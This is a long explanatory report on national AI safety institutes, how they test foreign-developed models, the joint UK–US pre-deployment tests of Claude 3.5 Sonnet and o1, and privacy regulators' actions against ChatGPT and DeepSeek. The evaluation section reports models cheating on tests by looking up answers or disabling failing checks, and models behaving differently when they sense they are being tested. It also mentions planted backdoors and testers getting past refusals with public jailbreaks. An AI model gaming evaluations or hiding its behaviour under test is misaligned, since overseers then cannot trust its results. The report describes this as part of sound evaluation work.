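# National AI safety institutes and the evaluation of AI models developed abroad

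## What national AI safety bodies do and when a model counts as foreign

A national artificial intelligence (AI) safety body is a public organization that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada and others followed. Their names vary and keep changing. The British body (the UK institute) began as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American body (the US center) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nine countries and the European Union (EU) cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

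*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the British government's reasons for testing models that developers already test themselves. Companies' tests followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only a government holds.

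Most governments that test advanced models are testing another country's products. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) notes that companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models. A model is foreign-developed for a given state when its developer is based elsewhere, regardless of where the model runs. An American model running in a German data center is foreign in Germany, and so is a Chinese model downloaded to a laptop in Berlin.

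The line between domestic and foreign models is less clear in Europe. Models from the French company Mistral AI are domestic in France and foreign in Germany, but domestic to the EU, whose AI law covers both countries. The line also blurs when a local company builds a chatbot on a foreign model, because the chatbot is a local product but its abilities come largely from training done abroad.

### Testing bodies, regulators and data protection authorities

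A testing body evaluates AI models and gives advice. The UK institute is the clearest example. According to its founding paper, it "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. If its staff find that a model gives real help with making a chemical weapon, they can tell the developer, ministers and allied governments, but they cannot order the developer to delay the release.

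A regulator can demand information, order changes and impose fines. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has these powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024, and it also has a role in evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's could act on its own findings.

A data protection authority, called a privacy commissioner in some countries, regulates only the handling of personal data. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, has such a commissioner. The zone's 2023 regulations forbid certain commercial uses of AI systems unless the operator meets set conditions, and the commissioner accredits the firms that certify compliance. An authority like this may have considerable power over a chatbot company that mishandles its users' conversations, but it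 has much less when a model explains how to culture a pathogen, because that need not involve anyone's personal data.

These distinctions are not always clear in practice or in the research. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some part in governing general-purpose AI across twenty jurisdictions, which exclude the United States and China. Fifteen were data protection authorities, and the study classed nine as dedicated AI regulators. Five of those nine, the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes, are testing bodies with no enforcement powers. Technical knowledge and legal authority tend to be held by different offices, and much depends on whether those offices communicate.

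### From a set of tasks to a score

A model evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model, with a rule for grading the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the usual sequence of steps. It draws on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US center released for comment in January 2026.

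The tester first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it measures, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The tester then chooses the test items, which are the individual questions or problems. A model that was trained on the items will score too high, so some testers keep their questions or answers private. Items that every strong model already solves do not help distinguish strong models from one another.

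Next the tester fixes a protocol that sets the wording of the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the method of grading. A model may do poorly only because the prompt was poor, so testers adjust prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do, which is called elicitation. Tuning on the same questions that produce the final score would inflate that score. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments and 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning. The tester does not look at the remaining 20 to 30 percent until the final run.

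A program can grade answers that are plainly right or wrong. A human, or a second language model applying written criteria, grades open-ended answers. Testers check a sample of the second model's grades against human ones.

How grades are combined into a score can change the conclusions readers draw. If a model solves 60 of 100 independent items, its score is 60 percent, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent, so another model that scored 65 percent might be no better. How repeated attempts are counted matters even more. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in one of every five independent attempts, its average score on the task is 20 percent. A measure called pass@10 counts the task as solved if at least one of ten attempts works, which gives an expected score of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.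 The average is more useful to a firm that needs a reliable tool, while pass@10 better reflects the situation of a criminal who can keep trying.

Models sometimes get high scores by cheating. They have looked up answers online or disabled checks they were failing, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt reveals that they are being tested. Testers read records of the runs to catch both problems, but they don't yet have a reliable way to detect that a model is aware of a test when its output doesn't mention it.

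### Capabilities, safeguards and security

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The UK institute has tested for skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, for autonomous behavior and for influence over people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Human uplift studies are more demanding. They measure what the model adds by comparing participants who work with it to participants who use ordinary means such as an internet search. Few governments ask for these studies. Schwab and colleagues found uplift testing in just two documents in their sample, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the UK institute's description of its own methods.

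Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Staff test them by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past the refusals. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that after two years of this work, the safeguards of every system the UK institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although protections were improving.

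Safeguards interfere with capability tests. A model that refuses a question about nerve agents scores zero on it even if it could have answered. To measure the underlying ability, testers need the safeguards switched off or defeated, and the Network wants them to record which method they used. When only the developer runs the model, the cleanest solution is for the developer to supply a version without safeguards, but a testing body with no legal powers can only request one.

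Security tests measure whether an intruder could steal the model, tamper with it, read its users' data or knock it offline. Foreign models also raise concerns about backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted and can trigger later. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists checking adversaries' systems for backdoors among the US center's official tasks. Security and safety don't guarantee each other, since a well-defended model may still give out dangerous instructions and one that gives harmless answers may still leak its users' conversations.

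### How foreign models reach residents

What a state can do about a foreign model depends largely on how the model is made available. A hosted model runs on computers managed by its developer or a cloud company, and people use it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run.

| Route | What the state can inspect | Whom it can address | Can access be withdrawn? |
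|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or website | The model's answers; anything deeper needs the developer's cooperation or a law that reaches it | The developer abroad, its local representative if the law requires one, app stores and internet providers | Yes, by the developer or its home state; a local block works less well, since some users get around it |
| An interface through which local firms build the model into their products | The local firm's product and records, and the model's answers | The local firm directly, the developer only at a distance | Yes; the developer can cut off the firm, and the state can order the firm to stop |
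| A domestic cloud company that hosts the model | The above, plus the host's security and records; the weights too if they are public | The cloud company and its customers | Yes, on that host; other copies or hosts may remain |
| Downloaded weights | The weights themselves, with any test the state can afford; not who is using them | Local firms and users, and sites that offer the download | Hardly; sites can remove the file, but existing copies keep working |

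A local representative is a person or firm that a foreign developer must appoint inside a country to answer to that country's authorities. Where no law requires one, a regulator may only be able to write to the company overseas.

Hosted models are the hardest to inspect. A testing body can open a customer account and query the model, but it sees only the version available that day. Testing before public release, known as pre-deployment testing, usually depends on an access agreement, in which the developer voluntarily gives the public body access to the model. Local firms that use a foreign model are much easier to reach. Banks, for example, already answer to a financial supervisor and can expect questions about any software they rely on, but the supervisor has no authority over the developer that trained the model.

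When a foreign model is hosted domestically, the state has a company within its jurisdiction, but results from tests done elsewhere may not apply. Hosts differ in how much text the model can process at once and in how far they compress its weights to save money. According to the Network, the same model can have materially different capabilities with different providers. A test of the developer's own service is therefore weak evidence about the copy in a local data center, unless someone checks that the two perform alike.

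By contrast, the US center could assess GLM-5.2 without relying on a Chinese server, because the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights for download in June 2026. Users can also remove the safeguards from such a model without permission, and neither Z.ai nor any government can recall the copies.

The government of a developer's home country can also cut off access to a model. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI news site Transformer. A country whose hospitals or banks depend on a hosted foreign model risks suddenly losing access to it as well as suffering from its failures.

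### Design choices

Governments setting up a safety body have faced the same few choices, often with the British example to look to. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney called the UK institute a template for others.

*Legal basis* is whether a statute creates the body and defines its tasks. The UK institute has no such statute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts this as a weakness, noting that politicians changed the institute's scope and name within 15 months of its founding. No statute defines the US center's tasks either. A body without a statute is quick to set up and redirect, but also easy to close.

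An institute's *host ministry* determines whose priorities surround its work. The US center is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the center of government, when the prime minister broke up its old ministry in July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

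*Power to compel* is the legal ability to make a developer hand over a model or documents, or change a product. A body without this power can test hosted models only on terms the developer accepts, but it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission.

Budget limits how many models a body can test and whom it can hire. Transformer puts the US center's funding at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and the UK institute's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. It also notes that the safety documents for several leading American models list vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the American ones. This may reflect the difference in funding, but developers write those documents and choose what goes in them. The British advantage may also come partly from the institute's closeness to ministers, as its chief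 technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

A body's *reporting line* is whom it answers to and who sees its results. In practice, this can differ from the official structure. The US center is formally part of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 the Associated Press found that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A tester that answers to a political office may get its warnings heard sooner but may find it harder to publish unwelcome ones.

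The state that bears the risk from a model often has no authority over its developer, and none of these choices changes that. If a criminal uses a model built in California to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, the harm falls on Kenya, but the developer was subject to American law when it decided how to train the model, what it should refuse and when to release it. Schwab and colleagues describe countries like Kenya as governing models from companies that they can neither license nor tax. They found 136 provisions on testing and verification, of which only six were in binding law. These countries also cannot assume that the developer's home government will press their case, because the US center's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

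## 2023 and 2024: the first institutes are founded without legal powers

On October 26, 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the government would create an AI Safety Institute. The following week Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced models. On the second day of the summit, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the institute would turn an existing taskforce into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). By the end of 2024 the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had also set up institutes or given the role to an existing body, but none of the six bodies could force a developer to hand over a model.

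### How each government set up its institute

Britain set up its institute through a policy paper from DSIT, the institute's host ministry. Ministers presented the paper to Parliament but did not ask for a law. The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, do its own safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Its early evaluations would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards and the risk that people lose control of a system. The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce, and DSIT promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until 2030 if the institute could show it still needed the money. The taskforce's researchers became the first staff, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the institute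 had dozens of researchers by October 2024.

The American institute followed President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* reported at the time that the administration had placed the institute inside NIST, which does not regulate companies. Araujo and colleagues put its budget at $10 million for 2024/25 and its staff at about a dozen. Its May 2024 strategy aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other institutions working on the subject. Two months later, the institute released draft guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models.

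Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. Its role was to survey work on AI safety, examine evaluation methods and create standards. It announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on tests its foreign partners had devised. One of its first products was a guide matching Japan's AI guidelines for business to NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Araujo and colleagues could not find a figure for its budget.

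In May 2024, Singapore made its existing Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute. The center was a research body founded in June 2022 with $37 million in set-up funding. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, from the Centre for Future Generations, lists the Singapore institute's subjects as testing, safer model design and ways of showing where AI-generated content comes from. A few months after the change of role, Araujo and colleagues could not yet tell whether its work had come to resemble that of the British and American institutes.

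Canada's government budgeted C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute in April 2024 and launched it that November. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing, describes an office inside the department that handles policy and international work, while other organizations do most of the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research received C$27 million, more than half of the budget, according to Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024). At launch, officials had not yet decided which risks to test for or whether to ask developers for models before release.

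*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that more than twenty countries endorsed the role of safety institutes at the second AI safety summit, which South Korea hosted in May 2024. South Korea opened its own institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The following month, the National Assembly passed a framework law on AI that provides for the institute, giving it a statutory basis that the British and American bodies lacked.

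### The case for a tester without powers

DSIT wanted to understand powerful AI systems before making rules for them, because it believed a government that did not understand them could not regulate them well. It also thought companies had become better at building these systems than at making them safe. Sunak later gave a blunter reason for public testing when he told The Star, "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." That is a good argument for having an outside body test models, but it does not explain why that body should have no power to reject them.

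In a policy brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Araujo and colleagues compare seven jurisdictions using governments' announcements, published plans and other analysts' work. They describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced models and had no regulatory powers. Evaluation was central to their work, and it fed into research, standards and cooperation with other governments and companies.

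The brief has no formal method for selecting or coding documents. It describes plans more than results, since the institutes were at most a year old and only Britain had published substantial evaluations. The grouping is also somewhat circular. The European AI Office opened at about the same time and was also tasked with evaluation, but Araujo and colleagues treat it as a different kind of body, in large part because it regulates. This makes it less surprising that the remaining three have no regulatory role.

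One advantage of having no legal powers was that an institute could start work sooner. An office that grants no licenses and imposes no fines needs fewer procedures to guarantee fair treatment, and it attracts less political opposition. In February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) reported that it had begun testing models before release, after almost eight months of operation counted from the taskforce's early days. The EU started designing its system in 2021 and opened the AI Office in early 2024. It took longer partly because it was negotiating powers that UK AISI still does not have.

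Recruitment was another consideration. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a narrow technical mission helped attract these researchers. The mission probably did help, but Britain also offered money, computing power and early access to models, and it isn't clear that a separate enforcement department would have deterred anyone.

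A company may share an unfinished model more readily with an institute that cannot punish it for what the institute finds. However, Araujo and colleagues also think that being part of government gave the institutes more influence, because companies that refused to cooperate risked tougher rules later. On this account, companies grant voluntary access partly because someone else might compel them to. If that becomes less likely, an institute loses influence even if its own mandate stays the same.

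Most of these countries also had no AI statute that could give an institute powers, so in 2023 and 2024 the choice was often between an institute without legal powers and no institute. A US president can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can give them authority over companies. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was stalled in a parliamentary committee when the Canadian institute opened.

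### Access by agreement

Without legal powers, the institutes had to negotiate for access to models. At Bletchley, eight major developers agreed to let the UK institute check their products before launch, but the institute then had trouble getting access, as Hemmadi reported. In May 2024 it published some test results without naming the models or companies, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

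The following month Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US center. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this access was probably shallow. Anthropic had mentioned its own internal techniques for getting answers out of a model that would normally refuse, but had not said that the British testers could use anything similar. This omission is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable because users have months to find ways around a model's refusals, while outside testers may have only a short time.

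The US center signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* states that each memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the center to access major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The center also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memoranda were not legally binding.

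### The first joint tests

The first published result of these arrangements was a joint British and American test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, 2024. A test of o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, followed. The two institutes ran separate tests and compared their findings. They did not say how many days they had before release, only that it was "a limited period".

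Staff tuned their prompts and software on a small set of development tasks, then ran the full set and shared their initial findings with the developer before release. In many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and a list of tools, ran the model's proposed command on an isolated virtual computer, and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

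To test hacking skills, the US center used Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions where contestants break into a system to find hidden text. In the o1 round, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. o1 solved 45 percent of the challenges at least once, but its average success rate per attempt was 35 percent. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and sorted them by the skill they required.

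| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

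Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Each challenge in the American hacking test is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the upgraded Claude finished one challenge behind the best comparison model. The standard error on its score is about 7 points. The o1 result is more interesting because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

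The published figures also differ in one place. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary of the o1 test, gives o1 a score of 36 percent on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, ten points below the best comparison model. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives both models 46 percent. Someone who read only the summary would think o1 was worse at these tasks than the best comparison model.

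Scores from the two rounds are also hard to compare. In the first round, the upgraded Claude scored 57 percent on a test of improving machine learning models. In the second, it was one of the models compared with o1, but the best score among those models on what looks like the same test was 49 percent. The testers may have left Claude out of that part or changed their agent software, which affects a model's score.

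On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, the upgraded Claude did much worse than human experts in most categories. When the US center gave it bioinformatics tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute ran biology tests but kept its findings private.

Both institutes routinely got past the upgraded Claude's refusals, and the American testers did so with jailbreaks that anyone could find online. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published four weeks after the launch, notes that other companies' models had similar weaknesses and that refusals are only one of a provider's safeguards against misuse, so the result would not by itself have justified a delay. Anthropic was in any case free to disregard the findings, and both companies were free to withhold their next models from the institutes.

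In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat it as a judgment on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a determined user might get more out of the model. The o1 results were further limited because OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, and the institutes did not test safeguards at all.

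Even so, the tests used expertise that few private evaluators could get. Experts from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the US center with its hacking tests, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. This supports the national security case for state testing, which UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* also makes.

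### Capture, goodwill and permanence

Critics at the time worried that the institutes would grow too close to the companies. The testers needed the developers' models, hired from the same small pool of researchers and relied on the industry's own commitments. Araujo and colleagues recommended openness as a protection, along with leaving enforcement to other agencies. The UK institute's results of May 2024 fell short of that standard because they did not name the models. The joint reports were more open, since they named the models and described methods and limitations in detail. Public employment may also help. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presented the UK institute as a place to study AI's dangers without industry's conflicts of interest.

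The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, raised a different objection in May 2024. It argued that developers can game tests, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a school or a hospital. DSIT had already conceded part of this in its founding paper, which warned that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities and might be unable to show that safeguards work. This admission makes it hard for ministers to use a successful test as reassurance.

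The most practical problem was that the institutes depended on companies' goodwill, and companies that can refuse a test can also influence what it covers. In an interview with Hemmadi before the Canadian institute opened, Melika Carroll of the Canadian developer Cohere said startups would be more likely to take part if the tests covered things customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Larger firms wanted the institutes to work together so that firms would not have to submit to each one separately. Both requests make sense for companies, and coordinated testing could spare everyone duplicate work. But a government may have good reason to run tests that no customer will pay for, such as checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

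By December 2024 the British and American institutes had tested new models from two of the leading developers before release, relying on the companies' goodwill. No statute had achieved that. The case for relying on goodwill was weaker for other countries. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the Japanese, Canadian or European bodies would work at the frontier of evaluation except through partnerships with Britain and the United States, given their resources, staff and access to the top companies. A Canadian official worried about an American model would therefore depend on the company's willingness to share and, quite possibly, on another government's.

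Some critics also feared that voluntary testing would make binding rules seem unnecessary. The timing of the American agreements gave them some grounds for suspicion. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the agreements came during a push for regulation that included a controversial AI bill in California. The timing doesn't show that the companies signed to weaken the bill, and an institute's findings could equally give legislators reasons to act.

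The lack of a statute also left the institutes exposed to changes of government. The UK institute had to keep justifying its funding, and the US institute had grown out of an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both survived a change of government, the UK institute in July 2024 and the US institute in January 2025, but the new governments changed their priorities in 2025. A statute could have made such changes harder, although it might also have required a list of tests that soon went out of date.

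### Later founders

Araujo and colleagues asked what additional institutes would contribute if they all ran the same general tests, and suggested that countries specialize. Japan, for example, could study the governance of computer chips. They also saw some value in overlap, because one institute may catch what another misses. The governments that later founded institutes set them up in different ways, mostly without a dedicated law.

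France set up an evaluation center in July 2024, built around the computing institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In January 2025 the government brought Inria and LNE together with the state cybersecurity agency and a team of digital regulation experts in a new national institute, INESIA. INESIA is not a separate legal entity, so it is closer to a standing partnership than to an agency.

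*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was consulting the public about an institute by October 2024. The government announced one in January 2025 under its IndiaAI Mission, a spending program, with universities and other partners doing much of the work. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and placed it in the industry department. By May 2026 it was operating and had signed an agreement with the AI Security Institute on evaluation methods and research sharing. Neither institute has its own statute.

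China's counterpart is harder to classify. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues found a Chinese AI Safety Network with little apparent government involvement and little published information. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes. The association is a coalition with no statutory basis, and its members keep their separate roles. China's testing rules come from outside the association. A national standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance on checking the output of generative AI for problems including ethnic discrimination, leaked trade secrets and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2025 list of members of the international network of institutes included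 France and Australia but not India or China.

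## 2023 to 2025: data protection authorities act against foreign chatbots

On March 30, 2023, seven months before Britain founded its institute, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by shutting off ChatGPT there. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because it had no AI law to enforce. It also had no access agreement with OpenAI. By the middle of 2025, privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Berlin had also acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, with less consistent results.

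### How privacy law reaches a company abroad

The GDPR can apply to a company that has no office in Europe. Under Article 3(2)(a), it applies if the company offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU and processes their personal data in doing so. Regulators look for signs that a service is meant for local users. The Berlin commissioner pointed out that DeepSeek's app worked in German and had a German description in the app stores. A company covered by this rule must normally also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 27.

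Article 58 lets a national authority restrict a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Such an order can effectively close a hosted chatbot, because the service can't answer users without processing their account details and whatever they type. The authority has to show that the company broke data protection rules, not that the model is dangerous.

Which authority can act depends on where the company is established. A company with no EU office answers separately to the authority in each member state where it has users. If it opens a main office in Ireland, for example, the Irish authority takes the lead in cross-border cases and the others have to work through it. This arrangement, called the one-stop shop, spares companies from dealing with more than two dozen regulators. It is also the reason Italy lost its fine against OpenAI.

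### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante acted after press reports of a March 20, 2023, data breach at ChatGPT. Its president issued the order alone as an emergency measure, and the authority ratified it in April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, lists other objections from that spring. Some of ChatGPT's output about people was false, and the service had no filter to check users' ages, although OpenAI offered it only to people over 13.

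IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, reported that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and told the Garante it wanted to find a solution. In mid-April the Garante set out its terms in a press statement, *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had until April 30 to meet demands about its privacy notice, its legal basis for using personal data, and the rights of users and other people whose data it held. The Garante also wanted an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15.

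ChatGPT was available again in Italy within weeks. *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave EU citizens a form to refuse the use of their data in training. OpenAI also introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The ban therefore led to changes that benefited people well beyond Italy.

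The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on November 2 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started using personal data, and had told people too little about that use. It also faulted OpenAI for lacking adequate age checks at launch and for not running the campaign ordered in April 2023.

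OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. In March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on March 18, 2026 she annulled the decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with whether the Garante had the authority to decide the case, not with whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The crucial date was February 15, 2024, when the Irish authority formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante had opened its proceedings about three weeks before that date and imposed the fine eight months after it. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that opinion, if a company gains a main establishment in an EU country while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority.

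The Garante argued that this rule covered only ongoing infringements. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered finished before February 2024. The judge disagreed, because the 2019 opinion says only that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. She also thought the Garante had the order of questions backwards, since an authority would have to examine the substance of an infringement to find out whether it was allowed to examine it. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

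*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, disputes this reasoning and warns of an enforcement gap. A company could launch a product without any EU office, wait for a national authority to open a case, and then move the case by setting up a subsidiary in another EU country. The Irish authority could still pursue the matter, so the company would not necessarily escape, but the original authority would lose control of the investigation.

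The ruling leaves more room for emergency bans. Tribunale di Roma notes that any authority concerned may take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, even if another authority has the lead. However, the judge also cited two rulings by Italy's highest court that made the Garante's power to penalize a company depend on the company having some presence in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had none. A broad reading of that passage would make it harder to penalize companies with no European office, even though Article 3(2) is meant to cover them.

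The Italian fine was also the only one of its kind. Canada's privacy commissioners and authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023. The Cross-Border Data Forum found that, as of March 2026, no European authority except the Garante had published a final decision covering the months around ChatGPT's launch.

### DeepSeek denies that it operates in Italy

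On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, where they got it and why they needed it. Garante's *IA*, a press release about the request, shows that the regulator also asked about their legal basis and whether they stored the data in China. The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. They said that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

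The Garante confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy. On January 30, two days after its first letter, it ordered both companies to stop processing those people's data immediately.

The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists DeepSeek's violations. The company had not properly answered the authority's questions or appointed an EU representative. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. DeepSeek also stored users' data in China without the protections the GDPR requires. The Garante warned that disobeying the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

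DeepSeek had withdrawn its app, but it did not accept that it had to obey the law, and its reply offered no changes to the product. The order was addressed to two companies in Beijing, not to Italian internet providers, so closing the website was up to DeepSeek. In March 2026 the Cross-Border Data Forum said that the ban was continuing and that DeepSeek was effectively excluded from the Italian market. That description fits the app stores, but the website was still open on the day of the order.

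### DeepSeek cooperates in South Korea

DeepSeek was more accommodating in South Korea, where the regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, investigators noticed that DeepSeek's app was contacting servers owned by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that users had not been told. The commission thought the problems would take considerable time to fix and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that DeepSeek accepted and that the app was removed from Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on February 15, 2025.

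The suspension covered only new downloads. DeepSeek's website remained accessible, and people who already had the app could keep it, although the commission advised them not to enter personal information (The Edge Malaysia, *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says*, 2025).

The commission announced its findings on April 24. In the month before the suspension, DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of the Chinese companies, a cloud provider linked to ByteDance called Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks. DeepSeek told the commission that it had sent the data to improve the user experience and had blocked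 the transfer of prompts since April 10, according to a report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had neither informed users nor obtained their permission (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The commission did not object to foreign processing as such, so its complaint was narrower than those of European regulators. DeepSeek could address much of it by changing the app and its privacy policy.

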